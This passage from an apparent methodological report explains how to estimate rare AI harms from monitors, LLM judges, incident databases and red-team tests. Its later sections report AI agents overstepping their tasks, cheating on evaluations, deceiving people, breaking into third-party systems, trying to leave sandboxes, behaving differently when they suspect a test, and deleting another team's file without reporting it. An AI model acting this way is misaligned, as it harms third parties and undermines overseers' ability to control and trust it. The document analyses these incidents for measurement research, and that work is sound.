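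Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, repeatedly resamples the reviewed cases. It doesn't work when the sample contains no missed cancers, because the resamples won't contain any either. Auditors who find no unflagged harms need to use the rule of three instead.

When AI harms are rare, the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity depends on a few reviewed cases. The estimate would have been 88% if reviewers had found two unflagged harms instead of five, and 60% if they had found ten. If they had read only 1,000 unflagged conversations, they would have had a 37% chance of finding no harm and concluding that the monitor missed nothing.

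Checking a random sample of negative results is easier for AI than for medicine. Cronin and Vickers suggest checking a large enough sample of people who test negative, but acknowledge that healthy people would then undergo unnecessary procedures. Reading unflagged conversations doesn't put anyone through a medical procedure, though it takes staff time and may intrude on users' privacy.

### When reviewers choose the worst-looking cases

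The correction assumes that the reviewed cases in each group resemble the rest of the group. Suppose instead that reviewers chose the 1,000 flagged conversations that looked worst. They again find 300 harmful ones, so the first table is the same. But only 900 of the other 9,000 flagged conversations are harmful.

The true total is now 300 + 900 + 990 = 2,190. The correction still gives 3,990, which is 82% too high, because it assumes that 30% of the other 9,000 are harmful when the true share is 10%. It also overestimates the monitor's sensitivity, giving 75% instead of 55%.

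The simplest solution is to choose cases at random within each group, which is not equivalent to taking the first cases to arrive. In a study of injured children, *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* (2015), Kassam-Adams, Marsac and colleagues followed the first 92 of the 205 children whom a questionnaire classified as low-risk. They found no differences in age, sex or early symptoms between the children they followed and those they did not. This is reassuring, but the children could still have differed in ways the study did not record.

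The corrected sensitivity for lasting post-traumatic stress was 100%, based on seven affected children. If one low-risk child had also been affected, the sensitivity would have fallen to about 76%, assuming that a similar share of children in each group completed the study.

A safety team may have good reason to read the worst-looking conversations first, since it may be able to stop a serious harm. It can keep doing so if it records what made them look bad, such as a high monitor score, and treats them as a separate group. In the example, the 1,000 worst-looking conversations would count once each. Reviewers would then read a random 500 of the other 9,000 and find about 50 harms, which would represent about 900 harms in that group and bring the estimate back to 2,190.

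When cases are grouped by several recorded signs of severity, some groups may be too small to sample well. De Groot and colleagues suggest multiple imputation, which fills in each missing verdict several times with plausible values based on similar cases and then combines the results. Like reweighting, imputation cannot correct for a reason for review that nobody recorded.

### Testing assumptions about detection

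If nobody recorded how reviewers chose their cases, the analyst can still calculate every combination of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the observed results. Kosinski and Barnhart (2003) proposed this method in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* and called the set of combinations the test ignorance region.

Alonzo applies the method to the stress echocardiogram study, in which 409 of 487 patients had no angiogram. Depending on how many of the 409 had heart disease, the test's sensitivity could be from 10% to 83%. Even with this wide range, the uncorrected figures of 74.1% sensitivity and 65.0% specificity cannot both be correct. If sensitivity was 74.1%, nearly all the unchecked patients with negative results must have been healthy, and specificity would have been at least 91%.

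For a rare harm, a calculation without assumptions is of little use. In the million conversations, it would say only that the number of harms is between 305 and 994,305. The analyst has to assume how strongly harm affected the choice of cases, as in the earlier example of the coding agent. An extension of the Begg and Greenes method that Alonzo attributes to Zhou makes this simple to calculate. If reviewers were k times as likely to choose a harmful case as a harmless one in the same flag group, the estimate for flagged cases becomes:

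estimated flagged harms = N₁ × h₁ ÷ (h₁ + k × (n₁ − h₁))

The formula for unflagged cases has the same form. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to the original correction. The table shows the estimated total in the illustration for different values of k.

| k for flagged cases | k = 0.5 for unflagged cases | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,978 | 3,990 | 3,495 |
| 2 | 3,743 | 2,755 | 2,260 |
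| 3 | 3,228 | 2,240 | 1,745 |
| 5 | 2,767 | 1,779 | 1,285 |

k would be below 1 if harmful conversations were harder to sample, for instance because users deleted them. In the example where reviewers chose the worst-looking flagged cases, the correct k for flagged cases is about 3.1.

The table is most useful when a decision depends on a threshold. If a regulator would act at 10,000 harms per million conversations, the decision is the same under every assumption in the table. If it would act at 2,000, the decision depends on how reviewers chose their cases, and the regulator should ask for a new random sample. The table leaves out chance error, so the analyst should also give a confidence interval for the estimate under each assumption.

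### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every verdict is correct, but small errors matter a great deal in the unflagged group. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations harmful, they will produce about five false positives among 5,000 unflagged conversations. All five harms behind the estimate of 990 could then be false positives.

An error rate that high is plausible. Dobi and colleagues compared the verdicts of single professional reviewers with those of policy experts. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so single reviewers must have had false-positive rates at least that high. The test cases may have been harder than ordinary content. Even so, a second person should check every unflagged case that a reviewer calls harmful. This takes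 little work because there are few such cases, but it won't catch harms that the first reviewer missed.

Companies increasingly use a language model as the reviewer, or "judge", because it can read far more than people can. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. With a large sample, chance error becomes small, but the judge's own errors remain. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for an imperfect test in 1978. If θ is the true rate, r the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the share of cases that the judge calls harmful is:

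p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a judge reads them all and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The judge then flags 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so the apparent rate is 1.089%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001.

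Recovering the number of harms depends on knowing the false-positive rate, f, almost exactly. An analyst who believed that f was 0.9% would estimate about 2,120 harms, while one who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations, and the estimate could still be off by about 560 harms. If they instead read 150,000 random conversations and ignored the judge, the margin of error would be only about 160 harms.

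Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge's measured specificity was 96.8% (3 errors in 94 pairs), so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the judge labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. A study of AI harm that used the same rule could report zero for a harm that occurs in 1% of conversations.

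A judge that misses most harms creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle customer transactions, which detected only about a fifth of known types of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover a rate in that case, so only independent human review could show how many defects the batch contained.

### Combining machine and human labels

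A newer approach uses a small set of human verdicts to measure the judge's average error directly. The analyst takes the share of all cases that the judge calls harmful, then subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the harm rate in a random sample that people also reviewed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the approach, describes it as closely related to a long-standing method in survey sampling.

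Suppose people review 10,000 of the million conversations and find 10 harms, while the judge flags 109 of the same conversations. The judge overstated the rate by 99 in 10,000, or 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 1.089% gives 0.099%, or 990 harms. The method is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the human verdicts are correct and the sample is random.

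The corrected estimate may still be imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human verdicts. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable weight makes the estimate at least as precise as human review alone. The table compares the standard errors of five ways to use 10,000 human reviews in the invented example, where the true number of harms is 1,000.

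| Method | Cases that people review | Standard error, in harms |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen | Random sample | 1,130 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | Random sample | 1,000 |
| Human verdicts alone | Random sample | 320 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | Random sample | 300 |
| Begg and Greenes | 5,000 that the judge flagged and 5,000 that it did not | 140 |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the judge, because its false positives outnumber the harms by ten to one. Tuning solves this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight of only about 0.08, but then they add little information. The judge is far more useful for choosing which conversations people should read. Even the last method has the weakness Cronin and Vickers identified. The judge misses only 100 harms among nearly a million conversations, so reviewers have about a 60% chance of finding none of them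 in a sample of 5,000.

Theory supports part of this ranking. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan and Gladen method in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also found that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference matches the most precise estimator available. That estimator takes the true share within each of the judge's two groups and averages the two shares, weighted by group size, as Begg and Greenes did.

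Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, using human verdicts for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the best methods and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's method. However, the true win rates were close to 50%, so false positives could not dominate the result as they do with a rare harm.

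Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan and Gladen method for a different reason. The method remains valid when harm is more common in the human-reviewed set than in ordinary traffic, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose a company tests the judge from the example on a set in which half the conversations are harmful. About 99% of the judge's flags in that set will be correct, compared with about 8% in ordinary traffic. An analyst who assumed that 99% of the flags in ordinary traffic were correct would greatly overestimate harm.

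But the judge's error rates may also differ between the human-reviewed cases and the traffic being measured. A reviewed set built from obvious harms will overstate how often the judge catches subtle ones. Drawing the reviewed cases at random from the same traffic avoids both problems.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human reviews. Their formula implies that the judge helps only if the harm is, roughly, more common than the judge's mistakes. The harm rate must be above about 1% for a judge with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and above about 0.1% if both are 99.9%.

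A company may also want to calibrate a judge on one AI system and reuse the results for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. When Fiedler applied the Rogan and Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero.

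Tuned prediction-powered inference, calibrated separately for each model, correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when sensitivity or specificity is low or differs between models. A developer that doesn't measure them again for a new model could report that harm had fallen when it had risen.

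## Estimating unrecorded harm from public incident databases

Usually only the company that runs an AI system can draw a random sample of unflagged cases. Outside researchers, and often regulators, have to work from public incident databases, which contain no uneventful cases. They can still learn something about unrecorded harm by estimating it from other data, comparing two lists of incidents, or working out how high the true rate could be. All of these methods rely on assumptions that they cannot confirm from the databases.

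### How the databases gather entries

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Some contributors submit cases they find through keyword alerts or machine translation, as well as articles they happen to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors, so the database's contents depend partly on what a few people read.

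The OECD monitor uses software to find incidents in news reports. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around ten incidents or hazards, although the same page also gives an average of 30. OECD does not verify the news reports and says the entries are probably only a subset of incidents worldwide.

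Both databases therefore miss most harms that never reach the news, and over-represent dramatic events and reports in English. Richards and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database's statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias". Harms that build up gradually are also unlikely to appear. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) cites the loss of critical thinking as an example. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the AI Incident Database's entries, cites workers losing their jobs to AI.

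How a database collects incidents also affects how many it appears to contain. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third database, AIAAIC, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. An analyst who used only one of these sources could reach a very different view of how common such incidents are.

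A single entry can also cover many harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry about a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another entry covers all the Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud using a discriminatory algorithm.

Entries can also appear long after the harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents. Among incidents where they knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. A count for the most recent year is therefore likely to grow.

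Severity ratings can add further distortion. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the entry as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to explore risks, but it makes the recorded harms look more severe than the evidence shows.

### Estimating self-harm conversations from company data

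Mengesha and colleagues studied a harm that databases record badly. They tried to estimate the number of conversations in which a US user sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They began by searching the two databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
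| Harms attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Harms left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 4 |

Of the 12 entries from 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were composite reports, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, and two of the composite reports accounted for nearly all of the total. One was about a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms.

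Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum for the true number of harms, which is risky when the counts include composite reports. OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, for example, is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, because those users have not necessarily received a harmful answer. Mengesha and colleagues removed composite reports and duplicates from 77 OECD monitor entries, leaving three cases with four harms. The same cleaning would leave the AI Incident Database with six individual cases and three safety tests for 2025.

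They then built a separate estimate from company figures and other published statistics:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms was between 60% and 75%. Scaling up to include the other platforms gives about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
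3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every platform, this gives about 51,000 US users a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end.
4. OpenAI had also published test results for several of its models. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

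Adding up the months gives the following totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (the exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

Surveys provided context but were not used in the calculation. In an October 2025 survey, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Surveys can reach people who never complained, but they measure rare events poorly. If 0.15% of users have such a conversation in a given week, a survey of 2,000 users about that week would include only about three of them, and it would miss anyone who had died.

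### Which assumptions matter most

The totals are proportional to the 0.15%, a figure for ChatGPT users from late 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues apply to two full years and to every other chatbot. They acknowledge that this could hide large differences. For example, character-based chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, and most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. The calculation also assumes a user has one relevant conversation a week.

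The 0.15% is itself a recorded rate, because OpenAI can count only the conversations it detects. The figure leaves out users who hint at suicide without giving an explicit sign. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

The Rogan and Gladen formula, applied here with invented error rates, shows how much detection errors could change the 2025 estimate. If OpenAI's detector found half of the relevant users and never flagged anyone else, the true share would be 0.30%, and the estimate would double to 8 million undesired conversations. If it instead found 90% of relevant users but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 others, the true share would be about 0.06% and the estimate about 1.5 million.

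The 0.15% affects the harms and the exposure equally, so the 60% and 33% shares do not depend on it. They depend on OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide. A model probably does better in ordinary conversations than in ones chosen for difficulty, but models can also get worse over long conversations, which a short test might not reveal. If the undesired share in real use were a quarter of the share in the tests, there would have been about 1 million undesired conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million.

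Mengesha and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million undesired conversations in 2025. That range seems too narrow, given that the main inputs come from one company and no one has independently checked them. The estimate is still informative, because even if it were 100 times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations that year, far more than the handful of individual cases in the databases. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report.

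### Estimating missing harms from the overlap of two lists

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. With two lists of incidents, the calculation is:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

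Medical researchers use capture-recapture to find cases that disease registers missed. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applies a version to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Allowing for missing cases raised the yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those sent to the Gulf, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the rest. The results depended on the choice of model, and six models gave totals of between 40 and 53 cases among those sent to the Gulf.

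Differences in severity can make the method's estimate badly wrong. In an invented example, 20 severe and 980 minor harms occur. Two lists each include 90% of the severe harms and 5% of the minor ones, and the lists are independent within each severity level.

| | Harms that occurred | On list A | On list B | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 |
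| Minor | 980 | 49 | 49 | 2.45 | 980 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 67 | 67 | 18.65 | 241 |

An analyst who pools harms of all severity levels estimates a total of 241, less than a quarter of the true 1,000. About 28% of the harms on list B also appear on list A, which suggests that list A includes 28% of all harms, but it includes only 6.7%. The overlap is misleading because it consists mostly of severe harms, which both lists tend to include. Estimating each severity level separately gives 20 and 980, which add up to the true total.

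Separating the levels leaves very few matches among the minor harms. With 49 minor harms on each list, two matches would give an estimate of about 1,200 and three would give 800. The chance of no matches is about 9%, and the formula would then give no estimate.

The correction also assumes that every minor harm has the same chance of being listed. Capture-recapture cannot count harms that had no chance of reaching either list. Suppose that half of the 980 are invisible to everyone and each list includes 10% of the other half. Each list would still contain 49 minor harms, but about five would appear on both, and the estimate would be 490.

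*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) shows a similar effect of severity in real data. It estimates that the records include 62% to 81% of migrant deaths on the route but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, so incidents with more deaths are more likely to be recorded. The model allows for shared influences on reporting, such as severity and weather, though some dependence between sources may remain.

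### Why two news databases are not independent

Mengesha and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Both are likely to include incidents that attract wide coverage and to miss those that no journalist covers. They therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate of total incidents too low.

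Suppose 1,000 minor harms occur and newspapers report 100 of them. Two databases each independently pick up half of the reported harms, so each has 50 entries and 25 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100. This is the correct number of reported harms, but an analyst may mistake it for the number that occurred.

Missed matches between entries can instead raise the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise five of the 25 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they told a language model to keep records apart if it was unsure whether they described the same incident, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule suits a catalogue, but it can inflate a capture-recapture estimate by leaving true matches unmerged. Their merged data are public, so an analyst could use them to count the overlap,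 but should check the uncertain matches first.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a related problem, gaps in AI agents' logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that counted every action, then interrupted the software that delivered the log entries. The main test had 277 usable runs, each with 316 to 353 actions. One outage affected both activity logs, much as a lack of press coverage affects both incident databases. Estimates from those two logs were on average 54 actions too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 runs.

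Theodoro solved most of the problem by also examining the state of the system after each run, which showed the effects of many actions whether or not a log had recorded them. With this evidence, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, all on a single test system. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

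Nothing in the estimates showed when they were wrong, either. In one simulation, the logs were more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than when the method worked. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to look at how the records are made, rather than at the estimate, to judge whether the method is suitable.

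For AI incidents, a hospital's records or an insurer's claims would make a better second list than another news database. Court filings are less suitable because lawsuits attract reporters, and many of the OECD monitor's matches on self-harm were about lawsuits. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help most if each entry stated whether the case first became known through the news.

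### How little a count proves by itself

If an analyst has neither provider data nor a suitable second list, the remaining option is to calculate bounds. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for finding the full range of answers that incomplete data allow, and for showing how far each added assumption narrows it. For a harm rate, the minimum is the recorded rate, as long as each entry describes a real and separate harm. The maximum depends on how many harms could have gone unrecorded. If that share is at most u, then:

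recorded rate ≤ true rate ≤ recorded rate ÷ (1 − u)

The table applies this to an invented system with 50 recorded harms in a million uses.

| Largest share of harms that could be unrecorded | Highest possible true rate, per million uses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 500 |
| 99% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |
| No limit assumed | 1,000,000 |

Without a limit on the unrecorded share of harms, the record shows only that the rate is at least 50 per million. Every other row depends on an assumption from outside the database. Using the median of 94% from studies of unreported drug reactions would give a maximum of about 830 per million. But doctors have an established system for reporting drug reactions, and chatbot users may have nothing similar. In the self-harm example, the OECD monitor recorded four harms, while an estimated 4 million conversations were undesired. These figures measure different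 outcomes, but the gap suggests that even 99.9% could be far too low a limit for some AI harms.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to incident data. Their Bayesian model splits the expected loss from a decision into the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. They want to know how much automation raises the chance that a failure leads to harm, and they note that databases favour highly visible events. They say that the range of possible effects of automation widens as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they do not calculate any bounds and leave the empirical work to others.

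Suppose a database records 50 harms per million decisions for a highly automated system and 10 per million for one with more human review. The recorded rates differ by a factor of five, but the true rates would be equal if 80% of the second system's harms went unrecorded and none of the first's did. An analyst who attributes the difference to automation therefore has to argue that reporting did not differ that much between the two systems.

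Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an association. To explain a fivefold difference, the hidden cause would have to be linked to both automation and harm by a factor of about 9.5 each. The E-value is useful if, for example, reckless companies also automate more. It does not address missing records, so it cannot replace the bounds.

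Srivastava and Sah's main case study is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They divide this loss by an estimated maximum of $500 million and by 0.9, their value for the effect of automation, and infer that each deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But they chose the case because it had failed, and an analyst cannot estimate how often deployments fail from one disaster without also counting the successful deployments.

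### When no rate can be given

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if experts cannot agree on a range. By that standard, the last two rows of the bounds table would not support a rate. An analyst should also not give a rate if there is no credible figure for exposure, however good the count of harms is.

Researchers often cannot count either the harms or the attempts in deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or for scams that use faked video. For fraud with cloned voices, the only denominator they could use was the broad population that might be exposed, rather than the people criminals had targeted, and they call this denominator weak.

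They also advise against relying on incident reports for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too private for people to report. Surveys and company data suit these harms better. If neither exists, the analyst can say which figure is missing and who could supply it. For the self-harm question, each chatbot company could supply its number of relevant conversations, its detector's error rates and the results of a random audit.

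A database can still support decisions that do not depend on the rate of harm. A few well-documented cases may be enough for a regulator to require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. An insurer setting a premium, however, needs to know how often such cases occur and cannot learn that from the same entries.

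## Interpreting failure rates from red-team tests

An insurer who cannot get a rate from an incident database might turn to red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for failures. Testers usually know how many attempts they made, so they can calculate the share that produced a failure. But their attempts are not typical uses of the system, so this share does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

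### How testers select failures

Testers choose situations in which they expect a system to fail, since a test it is sure to pass would teach them little. Many stop once they make it fail, and they write up the most striking cases.

Stopping as soon as the system fails can distort the measured failure rate, even if testers count their attempts carefully. Suppose a system fails in 1% of attempts at some task. Many testers each try until it fails once, then report one failure divided by their number of attempts. Their reported rates would average about 4.7%, because testers who see a failure early report very high rates. Dividing all the failures by all the attempts would give about 1%, as long as the total includes testers who gave up before seeing a failure.

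When a medical study recruits known patients and healthy controls, the investigators choose what share of the participants are ill, as in the spinal abscess study. The study therefore cannot show how common the disease is, but it can show how well a test separates the two groups. Red-team findings can likewise show that a failure is possible, whether a monitor detects it and whether a repair works, but not how common the failure is.

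The problem with red-team failure rates differs from verification bias, which an analyst can correct by checking some of the unchecked cases. Red-teamers create the cases themselves and may check every one, so there may be no unchecked cases to sample. The analyst instead needs to know how often such situations occur in real use, which requires data from outside the test.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how selection continues after testing. It collects 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own tests. In those tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it kept the ones it considered "most interesting" after what it calls a quick and ad-hoc review.

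In 25 of the 44 collected incidents (57%), the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. The share among all incidents could be much lower, because deception makes an incident more interesting and so more likely to be collected. For example, if 20 of 100 cheating solutions involved deception, and a reviewer kept 12 of those 20 but only 6 of the other 80, two-thirds of the selected cases would involve deception, compared with a fifth of the original ones.

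Of the other incidents, METR took 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference reflects which company published detailed accounts more than whose agents behave worse. Only one of the 21 comes from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes METR's finding that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

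METR notes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. This is partly a selection effect, because an agent that had succeeded at either would be less likely to appear in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

### Anthropic's simulated replication

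Anthropic's work on its 2026 break-ins produced both a failure rate from tests and a count of real events. Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, where an automated auditor gave each model a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

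Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave an isolated environment to complete coding tasks, and whether they would repeat a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
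|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

No column gives a model's general failure rate. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises but never tried to leave the sandbox, and Sonnet 4.6 looks much worse in the sandbox test than in the hacking exercises. The zeros in the last column are more informative because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of its runs, which shows that the scenario could elicit an attack from a model inclined to make one.

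The real record is very different from the red-team results. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among about 141,000, or roughly 4 per 100,000. Only one more had come to light by the end of its search of 481 million transcripts. Of the seven runs, only one involved Mythos 5.

The replication estimates how often a model does severe harm when it faces an impossible task, unclear limits and an auditor trying to provoke it. The rate from the July review also depends on how often such conditions arose and how many harmful runs the search found. The July rate's denominator covers several models and presumably includes many runs with a permitted solution, so it cannot give a rate for Mythos 5. The 481 million transcripts are even less comparable, because many did not involve hacking.

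The two results are therefore compatible. If models did harm in 82% of the runs where these conditions arose, six harmful runs would mean the conditions arose only about seven times. At a rate of 22%, as for Opus 4.7 in the simulation, they would have arisen about 27 times. Anthropic could check this by counting the real runs in which the internet was open and the task had no permitted solution. It could then divide each model's harmful runs by that model's count to get a rate closer to the one the replication is meant to estimate.

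### Why the simulated rates may not generalise

Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor adapts its approach to draw out bad behaviour. The company also doesn't know how often the conditions for that behaviour arise in deployment, and it says the results depend on details of how it built the auditor.

Failure rates are also hard to interpret because, in every run with severe harm, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it encountered as bots or actors. Because the environment was in fact simulated, a harmful action in it does not establish that the model would knowingly harm a real person.

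This objection is weaker for Mythos 5 than for the newer models, because Mythos 5 also described the internet as simulated when it attacked real systems. Tests could also understate how often models fail in real use, because Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better in it than they would elsewhere.

Replaying a real incident avoids some of these problems. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its own incident transcript, and the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of the reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. A small change in the text can therefore greatly reduce the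 failure rate.

Replays are less useful for comparing models, because the model under test starts from another model's earlier decisions. Opus 5 never took the next harmful step when Anthropic placed it in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it nearly always did in the transcript of an unreleased research model. Most of these comparisons covered only one further turn.

### Comparing models on the same scenarios

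A fixed set of scenarios makes comparisons between models fairer. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

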